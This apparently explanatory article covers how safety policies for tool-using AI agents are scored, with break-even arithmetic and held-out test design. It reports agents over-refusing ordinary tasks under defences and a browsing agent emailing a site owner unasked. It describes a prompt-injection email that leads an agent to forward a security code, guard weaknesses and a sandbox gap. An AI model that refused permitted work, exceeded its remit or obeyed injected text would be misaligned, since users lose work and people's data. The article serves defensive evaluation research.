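# Held-out normal and adversarial tests for judging safety policies on AI agents

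## Background: agents that use tools, safety policies and how both are scored

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as an email account, a file system or a bank's payment interface, that it can call to carry out a user's request. A safety policy is anything people add to the agent to prevent harmful actions, such as a paragraph of rules, a second model that monitors the first, a permission check in ordinary code, or extra training. Security researchers mostly call this a "defence", and some authors call it a "governance mechanism". Evaluators usually judge a policy by attacking the agent and counting how often the attacks work. This count doesn't measure whether the agent is still useful, so a policy that makes the agent refuse every request gets a perfect security score.

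In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested ten existing defences on simulated shopping, GitHub and household tasks. One of them, CaMeL, turns the user's request into a fixed program at the start and runs it under strict rules about where information may flow. With each of the four models in the main comparison, the agent under CaMeL completed 0% of the attackers' goals and 0% of the users' requests. Every task required the agent to choose later steps based on what it found in earlier ones, such as a checkout page that demands a login, and a program written in advance could not adapt in this way.

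A policy can let no attacks succeed either because it works well or because it also blocks legitimate actions, so counting attacks alone is not enough. *The Same Zero* (Yin, 2026) tested two policies of equal budget on one small agent, running 360 attacked cases and 20 legitimate ones against each. The first policy, a stern system prompt plus a keyword filter, stopped every attack but also every legitimate action. The second required a confirmation in the platform's own records and checked the arguments of each call. It stopped every attack and allowed all 20 legitimate actions.

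### The agent loop and prompt injection

Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, describe the loop inside a typical agent. A control program, the harness, gives the model the user's request and a record of the tool calls so far and their results. The model replies with the next tool call or signals that the task is finished. The harness runs the call, adds the result to the record and repeats the loop. The agent uses these calls to read and change the state of its workspace (mail, files, payments, code), which is called the tool environment.

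An agent's context is its weak point. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* that it combines trusted and untrusted inputs. The developer's instructions and the user's request are trusted, but tool results are not, because anyone may have written the web page or email that the tool fetched. Separators mark which text is which, but the model processes all of it as one sequence, so untrusted text can imitate trusted text. An attack that exploits this is called a prompt injection.

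Suppose a user asks the agent to summarise today's email, and the agent calls the tool that reads the inbox. One message is from a stranger but is written as an important note from the user, with instructions to find the security code that Facebook sent and forward it to a given address before doing anything else. On the next turn of the loop, the model's context contains both this text and the real request. If the model treats the text as an instruction, it finds and forwards the code, then writes a good summary, which may be all the user looks at. The attacker's goal comes from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), where attacks with goals as sensitive as stealing a login code rarely succeeded.

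In that example the user is the victim, but sometimes the user wants the harm, as when somebody asks the agent to draft a scam email. The agent has not been hijacked in that case, so a policy that only compares its actions with the user's request gives no reason to block them. Tiffany and colleagues state this limit of their system and leave such requests to the model's safety training and to content moderation. Both cases are adversarial tasks, in which a user or a third party tries to make the agent cause harm, but a good result on one is no evidence about the other. Agents also cause harm when there is no adversary. One web-browsing agent, after a search returned nothing, found the site owner's contact details and sent unsolicited emails.

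### Four kinds of safety policy

Wang and colleagues sort 41 of these policies by whether they work on text, on the model or on the execution of actions. Here it helps to sort policies by what the designer adjusts while building them, because the designer can overfit those parts, which means fitting them so closely to some examples that they fail on others.

Prompt rules take the least effort to add. A developer adds rules to the agent's standing instructions, repeats the user's request after every tool call, or puts markers around tool output and tells the model to obey nothing inside them (a technique called spotlighting). The developer tunes the wording, selection and length of the rules, which can be a form of fitting to data. *AgentGuard* (2026) distilled 15 detailed guardrails from 461 recorded failures of coding agents and kept 100 other tasks aside for the test. A rule written in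 response to a failure will probably fix that failure, but only fresh tasks can show whether it fixes anything else. Longer rules don't always work better. In *When Agent Governance Helps* (2026), a long procedure was neutral or harmful for models with little reasoning capacity to spare.

Prompt rules also depend on the model following them. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) had three models decide whether to allow proposed operations under a system prompt that required explicit approval before any dangerous operation. The models allowed 78.1% of the dangerous operations. In the AgentDyn tests, spotlighting did not reduce GPT-4o's performance on normal tasks, but it lowered the attack success rate only from 37.8% to 27.6%.

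A guard model is a separate model that inspects what passes in and out of the agent. Some guards screen the text that tools return, and others judge each call the agent proposes before it runs. Designers tune the guard's weights and its threshold, the score above which it raises an alarm. Choosing even this one number by looking at test results leaks information from the test into the policy. *Trust No Tool* (2026) lists this as one of three leaks that its evaluation has to rule out. The other two are identifiers or formatting that happen to correlate with the labels, and near-copies of the same case in both the tuning and test data. Guards can also learn a crude rule such as "instructions in tool output are attacks". On AgentDyn, which includes helpful instructions in its web pages and emails, one such guard cut GPT-4o's success on normal tasks from 53.3% to zero.

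Permission checks are ordinary code between the agent and its tools. The code checks the name and arguments of each proposed call, then runs or blocks it. Text in an email cannot change the rules. Jing placed a gate with 17 rules and an operating-system sandbox around an agent. These defenses reduced effective attack success from 98.3% to 7.7%, but also denied 11.1% of legitimate operations.

Here the designer tunes the rules themselves, which set the allowed tools, payees and folders. Tiffany and colleagues explain why no fixed setting is right for a general-purpose agent. Sending money is correct when the user has asked for a refund to someone and theft when the user has asked for an inbox summary, so a fixed rule must either allow theft during the summary or block the refund. They have a language model write a new policy for each request, which code then enforces, but the instructions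 to that model still need tuning. Rules tend to fit the tasks their author had in mind. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a strict list of approved payees blocked one legitimate first payment to a new payee, and success on normal tasks dropped from 100% to 80%. *ActPlane* (2026) took 28 violations that its rules had missed, let a model revise the rules once using that evidence, and caught 26 of the same 28 on a rerun. This shows that the rules can be repaired, but not how well the revised rules catch violations that the model had not just read.

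Training changes the agent's weights, typically by fine-tuning on harmless prompts and attacked ones. It has the most room to overfit because it can change every weight. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) put two harmless exam questions in one prompt. A Llama 3 model with a defence called StruQ refused the first question 6% of the time and the second 90% of the time. Without the defence, the same model refused the second question 4% of the time. They attribute this to the training data, where attacks often appear late in the prompt, so the model learned to reject whatever comes late.

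The damage can be worse with agents. Li and Zhao (2026) found in *The Autonomy Tax* that a Mistral 7B model trained with a method called SecAlign completed 1.0% of 97 agent tasks, compared with 50.5% for its base model. The researchers had added attack-like phrases to the tool output, but these can't fully explain the drop, because the model refused 46.4% of the tasks at the first step, before it had read any. "Completed" seems to mean only that the agent stopped on its own, not that it did the task well, since the completed and timed-out shares add up to exactly 100%. Meta's version of the defence, on a slightly newer Llama model, lost one point. In the AgentDyn tests, a 70-billion-parameter version completed 55% of normal tasks, compared with 10% for its base model. The evidence counts more against narrow training data and small models than against the training itself.

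### AgentDojo and its three scores

Many of these studies run AgentDojo or copy its design. Debenedetti and colleagues released it in 2024, and *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) described it as a standard framework for prompt injection research.

AgentDojo simulates four environments: an office workspace, Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each holds its state as data objects, such as an inbox or a calendar, and the agent works on these objects through 74 tools across the four environments. A user task consists of a request and a short piece of code that checks whether the agent did what the user asked, based on the agent's answer and the state before and after. An injection task consists of an attacker's goal and similar code that checks whether it was achieved. The attack text goes where the agent will read it while doing the user's task.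 Debenedetti and colleagues chose code over a language model as judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

The benchmark then pairs every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment. The workspace has 40 user tasks and 6 attacker goals (240 pairs), Slack has 21 and 5 (105), travel has 20 and 7 (140), and banking has 16 and 9 (144). In total, there are 629 attacked cases and 97 user tasks, which researchers also run with no attacker present. *SecOPD* (2026) reports 949 attacked cases for version 1.2.1. All of the added cases are in the workspace, which grew from 240 to 560. AgentDyn uses the same method, with 60 user tasks and 560 attacked cases.

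A run produces three scores. Benign utility is the share of normal tasks (legitimate requests, no attacker) that the agent completes. Utility under attack is the share of attacked tasks in which the agent completes the user's request without doing what the attacker wants. Attack success rate is the share of attacked tasks in which the attacker achieves their goal.

In a toy run, an agent tries each of ten user tasks twice, once without an injection and once with one. Without injections, it completes eight tasks, so benign utility is 8/10, or 80%. With injections, it completes only the user's task in five cases, both the user's and the attacker's in one, only the attacker's in two and neither in two. Utility under attack is 5/10, or 50%, and attack success is (1 + 2)/10, or 30%. The table adds two invented policies for comparison.

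| Toy agent | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 80% | 50% | 30% |
| Refuses everything | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Permission gate | 70% | 60% | 10% |

If we rank by the last column alone, the useless agent wins.

The case where the agent did both jobs counts only as an attack success under the definition above, but some researchers also count it towards utility under attack, which would then be 60% in the toy run. *SecOPD* warns that the scores are not mutually exclusive. The original results seem to have the same overlap. Against GPT-4o, the strongest attack wording reached its goal in 57.7% of cases, but the agent fell short on utility under attack in only 49.9%. If every successful attack counted as a loss of utility, the second figure would be at least as high as the first. Comparisons of utility under attack across papers are therefore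 a little unreliable.

In practice, safety policies change attack success, utility under attack and benign utility all at once. When Debenedetti and colleagues added an injection detector to GPT-4o, attack success fell to 8%, and utility under attack fell from 50.0% to 21.1%. False alarms also lowered benign utility from 69.0% to 41.5%, a drop that *The Price of Safety* (2026) singles out. A guard in *CT0* (2026) likewise reduced both successful attacks and finished tasks.

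The 2024 scores for undefended models are now out of date, but they show why attack success should be read alongside normal task completion. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 78.2% of normal tasks and fell to 33.9% of attacks, while Command-R+ completed 25.4% and fell to about 1%. Command-R+ was hardly safer in a way that matters to users, because weak models often fail at the attacker's task just as they fail at the user's. Newer models have shifted the baseline. In *aiAuthZ*, two undefended 2026 models resisted the stock AgentDojo attack in all 20 banking cases, so no policy could have reduced attack success further. Li and colleagues suspect that many recent models were trained on that attack template.

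Scores also depend on the tasks. Yin's gate and argument check did not reduce utility on the 20 legitimate scenarios that Yin wrote, but reduced it by 6.9 percentage points on AgentDojo's banking tasks. *Kairos* (2026), which enforces security at the boundary between agent and system, cut attack success on AgentDojo from 47.0% to 2.7% with no loss of benign utility. On more open-ended tasks, however, its utility under attack was 37.1%, compared with 55.5% for the undefended agent. Designers know some tasks better than others, and results on the familiar ones make a policy look better than it is. The standard that addresses both this problem and the problem of safe but useless agents credits a policy only for its gains, minus the useful work it prevents, on held-out normal and adversarial tasks. These are tasks that nobody used to build, tune or choose the policy.

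## What counts as a net benefit

To subtract lost work from prevented harm, an evaluator needs one unit for both. The value of a completed task is a convenient choice. Let *V* be that value, *H* the harm of one successful attack, and *p* the share of the agent's tasks that come with an attack. The evaluator runs the same agent on the same tasks with and without the policy and records the change in benign utility (Δ*B*), in utility under attack (Δ*U*) and in attack success rate (Δ*A*). If the policy costs *c* per task to run, the average gain per task is

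net benefit = (1 − *p*) × *V* × Δ*B* + *p* × (*V* × Δ*U* − *H* × Δ*A*) − *c*

A policy that works makes Δ*A* negative, so the term with *H* adds to the total. Over-blocking makes Δ*B* negative, and that loss applies to every task without an attacker, which is probably nearly every task an ordinary office agent does.

A benchmark can supply the three changes, but not *p*, *V* or *H*. AgentDojo puts an injection into every attacked case, so its scores don't measure how often attackers write to a real inbox. Operators have to estimate these numbers, mostly by guessing. It is often easier to work out how bad an attack must be, in units of *V*, before the policy has a net benefit.

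### The break-even point for one guarded agent

*CT0* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) reports enough counts to do this sum for three guards. The agent was a small model, with about four billion parameters, specialised for security work. It attempted 32 AgentDojo tasks, once without an attack and once with each of two fixed attack wordings. Each guard inspected the text that tools returned and any proposed action that would change the environment. The scoring guard estimated the probability of an attack from the model's internal state and blocked at 50% or more. The verdict guard had the same model write a judgement. The pattern guard looked for fixed text patterns.

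| Policy | Normal tasks done (of 32) | Attacked tasks done safely (of 64) | Successful attacks (of 64) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 23 | 36 | 16 |
| Scoring guard | 13 | 24 | 4 |
| Verdict guard | 22 | 20 | 2 |
| Pattern guard | 25 | 18 | 0 |

Suppose 1% of tasks come with an attack, leaving aside running costs and utility under attack for now. The scoring guard loses 10 of 32 normal tasks, or 31.25%. Since 99% of tasks are normal, the loss is 0.309 *V* per task. The guard prevents 12 of 64 attacks, or 18.75%, but only 1% of tasks have one, so the gain is 0.001875 *H* per task. It therefore breaks even when *H* is 165 *V*. The verdict guard loses 0.031 *V* and gains 0.0022 *H* per task, so it breaks even when *H* is about 14 *V*.

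An operator who thinks a hijacked task is about as bad as fifty unfinished ones should therefore install the verdict guard and reject the scoring guard. The difference between the guards is less clear from attack success alone, because they cut successful attacks by 88% and 75%. The verdict guard's break-even point of 14 *V* is uncertain, though, because it is based on a single lost normal task. Three lost tasks would have raised it to 42 *V*.

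Adding utility under attack back in makes little difference at this attack rate, moving the break-even points to 166 *V* and 15 *V*. It makes a large difference for the pattern guard, which stopped every attack but halved the number of attacked tasks that the agent finished safely. If we also count runs where the agent did both the attacker's task and the user's, completed attacked tasks fell from 42 to 18. The pattern guard's two extra normal tasks are probably noise, because a filter has no obvious way to make an agent better at harmless work. If the guard's true effect on normal tasks is zero, all its gains and losses come from attacked tasks, so *p* cancels out and the guard breaks even at 1.1 *V*.

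The next table gives the break-even value of *H* at three attack rates, with utility under attack included. In the last column, the policy is to switch the agent off.

| Share of tasks attacked | Scoring guard | Verdict guard | Pattern guard (no effect on normal tasks) | Switching the agent off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,666 *V* | 144 *V* | 1.1 *V* | 2,874 *V* |
| 1% | 166 *V* | 15 *V* | 1.1 *V* | 287 *V* |
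| 10% | 16 *V* | 2.4 *V* | 1.1 *V* | 28 *V* |

For the two guards that lost normal tasks, a tenfold error in the estimate of *p* changes the answer about tenfold. The pattern guard looks worthwhile throughout, but the experiment used only two attack wordings. A list of patterns that matches both would stop all 64 attacks but might miss a third wording entirely. The formula can't correct for that, because it uses the Δ*A* measured in the test.

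The comparison also has to use the same agent. Mayoral-Vilches tested the scoring guard separately, in an offline test where models extracted facts from 165 documents containing injected instructions. The security model's general-purpose base model extracted the facts in all 165 cases and made no extra tool requests. With the guard added, it succeeded in 144. The guard had nothing to prevent on that test, so its measured net benefit was negative however large *H* is.

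### Decision curves in medicine

The term "net benefit" comes from the evaluation of medical tests. In *Decision curve analysis*, Vickers and Elkin (2006) wanted a measure that accounted for what happens to patients after a prediction, which accuracy alone does not. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* traces the underlying idea to an earlier formula by Peirce, who multiplied true positives by a profit, subtracted false positives multiplied by a loss, and divided by the number of cases.

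Profit and loss are hard to measure directly, so Vickers and Elkin inferred their ratio from a choice. Suppose treating a sick patient brings a profit *P* and treating a healthy one brings a loss *L*. As *Decision curve analysis revisited* sets out, a doctor should treat a patient whose probability of disease is *q* whenever *q* × *P* exceeds (1 − *q*) × *L*. At the threshold probability *t*, where the doctor is just willing to treat, the two sides are equal, so *L*/*P* = *t*/(1 − *t*). A man who would accept a biopsy at a 20% risk of cancer, but not at a lower risk, is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Dividing Peirce's formula by the profit gives

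net benefit = true positives/*n* − (false positives/*n*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

where *n* is the number of patients. The unit is one true positive.

*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) uses a hypothetical study in which 10% of men have high-grade prostate cancer and a test has 40% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Among 100 men, the test finds 4 of the 10 cancers and sends 9 of the other 90 men for a needless biopsy. At a threshold of 10%, nine needless biopsies cancel out one cancer found, so the test's net benefit is 4 − 1 = 3 per 100 men. Biopsying everyone scores 10 − 10 = 0, the same as biopsying nobody. At a threshold of 5%, which represents a patient more worried about cancer, the test scores about 3.5 and biopsying everyone about 5.3, so that patient would do better to have the biopsy without taking the test.

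Just as doctors compare a test with treating everyone and with treating no one, an operator can compare a policy with switching the agent off and with leaving it unguarded. In the CT0 experiment, at an attack rate of 1%, the scoring guard is better than both alternatives only if *H* lies between 166 *V* and about 650 *V*. Above that range, the four attacks it lets through do more harm than the 13 normal tasks are worth.

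A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds because patients differ. Operators differ too, so a bank and a recipe website should be able to use different values of *H*. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) adds that any average over the range should include only plausible thresholds, such as 5% to 20%, because extreme values can otherwise dominate the result. Vickers and colleagues also describe a "test harm" that investigators can subtract when a test is costly or invasive, which plays the same role as *c*.

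By the same reasoning, a guard that outputs the probability of an attack should block an action when that probability exceeds *V*/(*V* + *H*). If *H* is 99 *V*, the threshold should be 1%. The scoring guard's threshold of 50% makes sense only if a successful attack is exactly as bad as a lost task.

The 50% threshold also makes sense only if the guard's probabilities are accurate, and these were not. It was too lax in the offline test, where the scoring guard flagged only 21 of 165 attacks and none of the 70 harmless documents, even though it ranked attacks above harmless documents almost perfectly. The same threshold was too strict on AgentDojo, where it caused the agent to fail ten normal tasks.

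The analogy is weakest for the value of *p*. Researchers can count how many men in a clinic have cancer, and tumours don't change in response to the test. But attacks may become more common once an agent handles money, and attackers can change their methods when a policy stops them.

### Running costs and bundled policies

Researchers seldom measure *c*. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reviewed agent defences and found that the largest group of papers discussed cost only qualitatively or theoretically. IPIGuard, one defence with published figures, kept attack success below 1% and benign utility at 67.7%, using 14,605 tokens and 13.88 seconds per task. To calculate its net benefit, an operator would still need the same four figures for the undefended agent.

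Running a safety policy can cost more than its false alarms do. In the study of privileged agents described earlier, Jing paid an average of $0.22 each time a language model judged a proposed operation, and the most expensive model cost roughly 400 times as much as the cheapest. The permission gate used no tokens. If an agent proposed ten such operations on a task worth $20 to its user, checking them at the average price would cost $2.20, or 0.11 *V*. If the verdict guard from the CT0 experiment cost that much per task, its break-even point at a 1% attack rate would rise from 15 *V* to about 66 *V*.

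Some calculations include running costs but leave out lost work. *CivicShield* (2026), a proposed defence for government chatbots, would roughly double the cost of each query. Its break-even formula divides the extra cost per query by the cost of an incident to find the incident rate at which the defence pays for itself. The net-benefit formula gives the same rate if the defence prevents every incident and never blocks a legitimate query. Because the break-even formula leaves out blocked legitimate queries, a chatbot that refused every query would also pass this test, at a lower cost.

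When a policy has several parts, each part needs its own comparison, because the benefit of one can hide the net harm of another. Jing's rules and approval checks, without the sandbox, denied no legitimate operations and let through 30.8% of attacks. Adding the sandbox lowered attack success to 7.7% but caused all the false denials. At an attack rate of 1%, the whole package beats the undefended agent once *H* exceeds about 12 *V*, where *V* is now the value of a single operation. Adding the sandbox to the other two parts gives a net benefit only once *H* exceeds about 48 *V*. Between those values, an operator who compared only the full package with no defense would install a sandbox that does more harm than good.

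### Four decision rules

Few researchers compute a weighted sum like the one above. There are at least three other ways to choose between policies, and they don't all lead to the same choice on the CT0 results.

With a weighted sum, the operator picks the policy with the highest net benefit. At an attack rate of 1% and *H* = 50 *V*, the pattern guard comes first (0.12 *V* per task), followed by the verdict guard (0.08 *V*), no guard (zero) and the scoring guard (−0.22 *V*). This again assumes that the pattern guard has no effect on normal tasks. The ranking depends on guesses about the attack rate and the ratio of *H* to *V*, which can't be seen in the final number. The sum also doesn't show how losses are spread across users. A policy that blocks one task in five for everybody gets the same score as one that blocks every task for a fifth of the users, such as those who often pay new suppliers.

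Another rule is to set a cap on lost utility and choose the policy with the fewest successful attacks among those that stay under it. *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) states its aim this way, because otherwise an agent that refuses everything would win. With a cap of 10%, a policy must complete at least 21 of the 32 normal tasks, which excludes the scoring guard, and the pattern guard wins. This rule ignores lost work up to the cap and rejects any policy that exceeds it, however many attacks that policy stops. A policy that loses 9% of normal tasks would therefore beat one that loses none if it stopped a single extra attack. The result also depends on which tasks the cap covers. If the same 10% cap applied to attacked tasks, a policy would have to finish 33 of them safely, and all three guards would fail.

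An evaluator can also set two tests and require a policy to pass both. Suppose a policy must at least halve successful attacks and lose no more than two of the 32 normal tasks. The verdict and pattern guards pass, and the scoring guard fails. This rule is easy to explain and to write into a contract, but a pass doesn't show how far the policy was from the limits. A policy can also pass the utility test because the test was too small to detect the damage. Jing's system denied 6 of 54 legitimate operations, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.2% to 22.2%. An evaluator with a limit of 10% could not tell whether the true rate was above or below it.

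The Pareto frontier uses no weights or limits. It drops a policy only if another is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. When the scores are benign utility and attack success, only the pattern guard remains, because it has the best result on both. Adding utility under attack as a third score keeps all four policies on the frontier. Having no guard is best on that score, the pattern guard is worst, and the other two policies fall in between while doing better than the unguarded agent on attack success. Even the scoring guard remains, although it loses ten normal tasks. The frontier is useful for discarding clearly inferior policies, but it doesn't show how large the differences are, and the choice of scores can decide the result.

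The most useful results to publish are the raw counts and the break-even value of *H*. Readers can then apply whichever rule they prefer, which they can't do with only a verdict or a ranking.

### How a composite score can mislead

A composite score is a weighted sum with preset weights. In *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) train agents on explanations of their own failures and compare models by a "trade-off" score, which is utility under attack plus 100 minus attack success rate, all in percentage points. The score excludes benign utility.

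On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, the undefended Llama model had a composite score of 101.9, while Meta-SecAlign, Meta's version of the SecAlign defence, scored 117.1. The composite rose because attack success fell from 23.8% to 2.9%, which outweighed a drop in utility under attack from 25.7% to 20.0%. But benign utility fell by almost half, from 52.4% (11 of 21 tasks) to 28.6% (6 of 21). A reader who looked only at the composite would see a 15-point improvement and miss this loss.

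This score is the net-benefit formula with no running cost, *p* = 1 (every task comes with an attack) and *H* = *V* (a successful attack is only as bad as one unfinished task). With an attack rate of 1%, Meta-SecAlign would have a net benefit on these tasks only if *H* exceeded about 113 *V*. An agent that refused everything would score 100, less than two points below the undefended model.

The score can also understate a defense's benefit. On the travel tasks, the team's own model scored 107.1, slightly below the undefended model's 108.6. Yet it completed 5 of 20 normal tasks instead of 2, and successful attacks fell from 4.3% to zero. Only utility under attack got worse, falling from 12.9% to 7.1%. At an attack rate of 1%, the overall change is a gain for any value of *H*.

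Wang and colleagues report benign utility next to the composite, so readers can check this. Across the four environments combined, their Llama model improved on all three of AgentDojo's scores, a benefit that is clear without the composite. Their result on a second model, Qwen3-8B, is less clear. The composite rose by 12 points as attack success fell from 17.0% to 1.1%, but benign utility also fell, from 60.8% to 51.6%. That version breaks even at about 58 *V* if 1% of tasks come with an attack. Its running cost is slightly lower, since the trained model generated an average of 443 tokens, compared with 516 for the original.

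### Harm that nobody can undo

Some people will object to the formula because it puts irreversible harm in the same sum as convenience. Enough finished errands can then outweigh an emptied bank account or a leaked medical record, even though the person who suffers the loss may not be the person whose errands got done. A leaked record also can't be made private again, whereas an apology and a refund can make up for a blocked email.

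In *Resourced Authority*, Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026) build this view into a mathematical model of how the people affected by an agent could control it. Supporters and opponents contribute to two opposing funds, and the balance between them determines how much computing power the agent receives. A safety ceiling that contributors can't change limits the total. An agent outside its certified safe range receives no computing power, however many people support it. Chandra and colleagues leave catastrophic and irreversible harm out of the bargaining.

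If the formula stayed the same and *H* were infinite, switching the agent off would always be the best option. The verdict guard let 2 of 64 attacks through, so an infinite *H* rules it out. The pattern guard let none through, but 0 of 64 is compatible with a true rate as high as 4.6%, even for the same two wordings. Most people who make the objection want to put some actions out of the agent's reach, not to switch it off. A limit on measured attack success can't do that, but ordinary code can limit the actions themselves, for example by stopping an agent from deleting backups or from sending more than a certain sum without the user's confirmation. Reversible harms can stay in the formula, each kind with its own *H* and its own attack success rate.

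Even a hard limit causes some work to be lost, and an evaluator should measure how much. Two limits can rule out the same harm but block very different amounts of work, as Yin's keyword filter and confirmation check did. An evaluator who refused on principle to count lost work would have had no reason to prefer the check. Operators are also likely to switch off a limit that interferes with their work every day, which removes its protection.

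The limit itself needs attack tests, because code that seems to block every violation may have gaps. When Jing reran the attacks against the real sandbox, one of the 66 it could evaluate deleted a decoy file outside the agent's workspace. The sandbox blocked such deletions on the workspace's disk volume but not on another volume, and the command finished without an error.

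## What it means for a test to be held out

A held-out test consists of tasks that had no influence on the policy. Holding out normal tasks matters as much as holding out attacks, because a designer who keeps seeing the same false alarms can add exceptions until those alarms stop.

### Training, development and test sets

Designers usually divide their tasks into three sets. They build the policy from the training set, compare versions of it on the development set, and judge the final version on the test set.

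Even a policy written by hand has a training set. Suppose a developer runs an agent on 50 tasks, reads the record of a task in which the agent paid a fake invoice, and adds a rule that every invoice must match an order. The developer has fitted the policy to that task, just as a training algorithm fits a model's weights to data. If the developer then tries three wordings of the rule on 50 other tasks and keeps the best one, those tasks are the development set. To learn how well the rule works, the developer needs a third set of tasks.

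*HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) built this separation into software. It asked AI models to improve another agent's harness. The models could read full records of the agent's work on one set of tasks but saw only an average score on a second set. A server ran the test tasks after each model had submitted its final version. The paper calls the first set "development" and the second "validation", but by the definitions used here they are the training set and the development set. Names vary this much across the field, so it is safer to identify a set by how researchers used it.

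When a program both builds the candidates and chooses among them, two sets can be enough. *HarnessFlow* (2026) split each benchmark once, searched for a better harness on about a third of the tasks, and used the rest only for the final test. It is hard to ignore the test set when another version scores higher on it. During the search in *MemoHarness* (2026), one version of an agent scored 0.833 on the test set of a benchmark of command-line tasks. The researchers kept the version with the best validation score and accepted a lower final result. Choosing the 0.833 version would have turned their test set into a second development set.

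### Optimism, and the best of twenty

A policy's gain on the tasks used for tuning is usually larger than its gain on held-out tasks. The difference is called optimism. If a set of rules raises safe completion from 60% to 80% on the tuning tasks, but from 60% to 68% on held-out tasks, the optimism is 12 points. The net-benefit formula should use only the 8-point gain on held-out tasks.

Some optimism comes from rules that fit individual tasks too closely. But selection alone can create it, even if nobody reads a single task. Suppose a team writes twenty rule sets, all of which would succeed on exactly 70% of tasks in the long run, and scores each of them on the same 100 tasks. The standard error of each score is

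√(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) = 0.0458

or about 4.6 percentage points, so the scores scatter around 70% roughly like draws from a normal distribution with that spread. If the errors are independent, the chance that all twenty scores lie less than *z* standard errors above 70% is Φ(*z*)^20, where Φ(*z*) is the chance that a single score does. This reaches one half at *z* = 1.82, which is the median of the highest score. The mean is slightly larger, 1.87, because the highest score occasionally lands far above the rest. The team should therefore expect its best rule set to show

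70% + 1.87 × 4.58 points ≈ 78.5%

On fresh tasks, the expected score of the same rule set is 70%. If the agent without any rules also succeeds 70% of the time, the team will report a gain of 8.5 points that doesn't exist. The best of a hundred rule sets would score about 81.5%. With 400 tasks instead of 100, the best of twenty would score about 74.3%.

The same thing happens to attack success rates. If twenty guards each let through 10% of attacks in the long run, the best of them on a sample of 100 attacks will let through about five. A team could halve its reported attack success rate by testing twenty equally good guards and reporting only the best result.

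Among realistic cases, the expected excess is largest when the rule sets' errors are independent. All twenty rule sets face the same tasks, and an easy task is easy under most of them, so their scores are correlated. If the correlation between any two is 0.5, the expected excess is multiplied by √0.5, which reduces it to about 6 points. Small edits to one policy probably have a higher correlation than that. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (Nguyen, 2026) reports eight runs of an unchanged coding agent on 128 tasks. The agent never solved 83 of them and always solved 10, so all the variation between runs came from the other 35.

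Selection still produced misleading results in Nguyen's project. Three changes to the agent looked like improvements on the screening tasks, where they beat the original by 1.0 to 6.2 points. Nguyen then tested each change once on new tasks, with a pass rule fixed in advance. Two scored slightly below the original (−0.35 and −0.39 points). The third gained 4.10 points and may well be a real improvement, but its p-value of 0.0405 was above the required 0.025.

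Other recent work on agents shows the same pattern. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), a program chose prompts by their scores on only 24 tasks, where the standard error is about twice as large as with 100. On 500 tasks about other topics, the chosen prompts raised the score from 0.702 to 0.781, a smaller gain than on the 24 tasks. The researchers attribute the smaller gain to choosing prompts on a small sample with a noisy judge. In Ursekar and colleagues' experiments, the final test score was lower than the best validation score in 115 of 162 runs. They don't attribute this to selection alone, since the validation tasks may have been easier.

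AI agents that run their own experiments are also prone to this mistake. In one benchmark studied in *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026), 194 of 324 follow-up experiments built on an improvement that was not real. Rerunning the same configuration changed the result more than most of the agents' ideas did. A team that lets an agent tune its safety rules should probably keep the test set where the agent can't access it.

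### When the development set is part of the test set

Researchers can easily use a test set for selection without noticing. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, trained a small model to use no more authority than a task requires. They set aside 500 tasks and trained on 1,500 others. They trained the model three times with different random seeds and compared the results on 206 of the held-out tasks, where the three models completed 86.0%, 97.6% and 86.3% of attempts safely. They chose the best model and reported that it completed 98.5% of attempts safely on all 500 held-out tasks, compared with 64.4% for the untrained model. Choosing the model on the 206 tasks made them development tasks, even though it had never trained on them.

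The damage here is probably small. A lead of 11 points on 206 tasks is too large to be luck in the choice of tasks, so the chosen model is better at this kind of work. But the result overstates how well the training method works. The three trained models averaged 90.0% on these tasks, compared with 61.7% for the untrained model, so somebody who repeats the training once should expect a result closer to 90% than to 98%.

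Tu and Tu also ran the chosen model on ToolPrivBench, an outside benchmark that measures how often agents pick a more powerful tool than they need. With the default prompt, the rate was 45.2% before training and 45.0% after. They then wrote 200 new training tasks in the style of ToolPrivBench, trained the model further, and brought the rate down to 38.1%. They checked that none of the new tasks copied the benchmark, and they present the drop as evidence that the method generalises. But they chose what to train on after seeing where the model failed, as the developer with the invoice rule did, so ToolPrivBench was partly a training set by the second round. The drop shows that training can reduce this weakness, but another benchmark would be needed to show that the improvement extends any further.

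### AutoSpec: edited rules and an audit of their score

*AUTOSPEC* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) automates the work of reading failures and editing rules. Its program starts with expert-written safety rules and traces, which are records of agent sessions that people have labelled safe or unsafe. Each rule combines predicates, or yes-or-no facts about an action, such as whether it makes a network call. The program runs the rules over the traces and collects the mistakes. A logic solver then looks for the smallest combination of predicates that separates the missed unsafe traces from the false alarms. The program turns this combination into possible edits, scores each edited rule set on the labelled traces, keeps the best one if it beats the current rules, and repeats.

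In the worked example, the starting rule flags every network call. It wrongly flags nine safe scripts that fetch software packages, so the program adds an exception for package managers. The rule also misses a script that steals credentials by a route the network predicate doesn't detect, so the program adds a second rule that flags actions that read credentials and contact an outside host.

The score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged traces that are unsafe) and recall (the share of unsafe traces that the rules flag). An F1 of 1 means the rules flag every unsafe trace and no safe ones.

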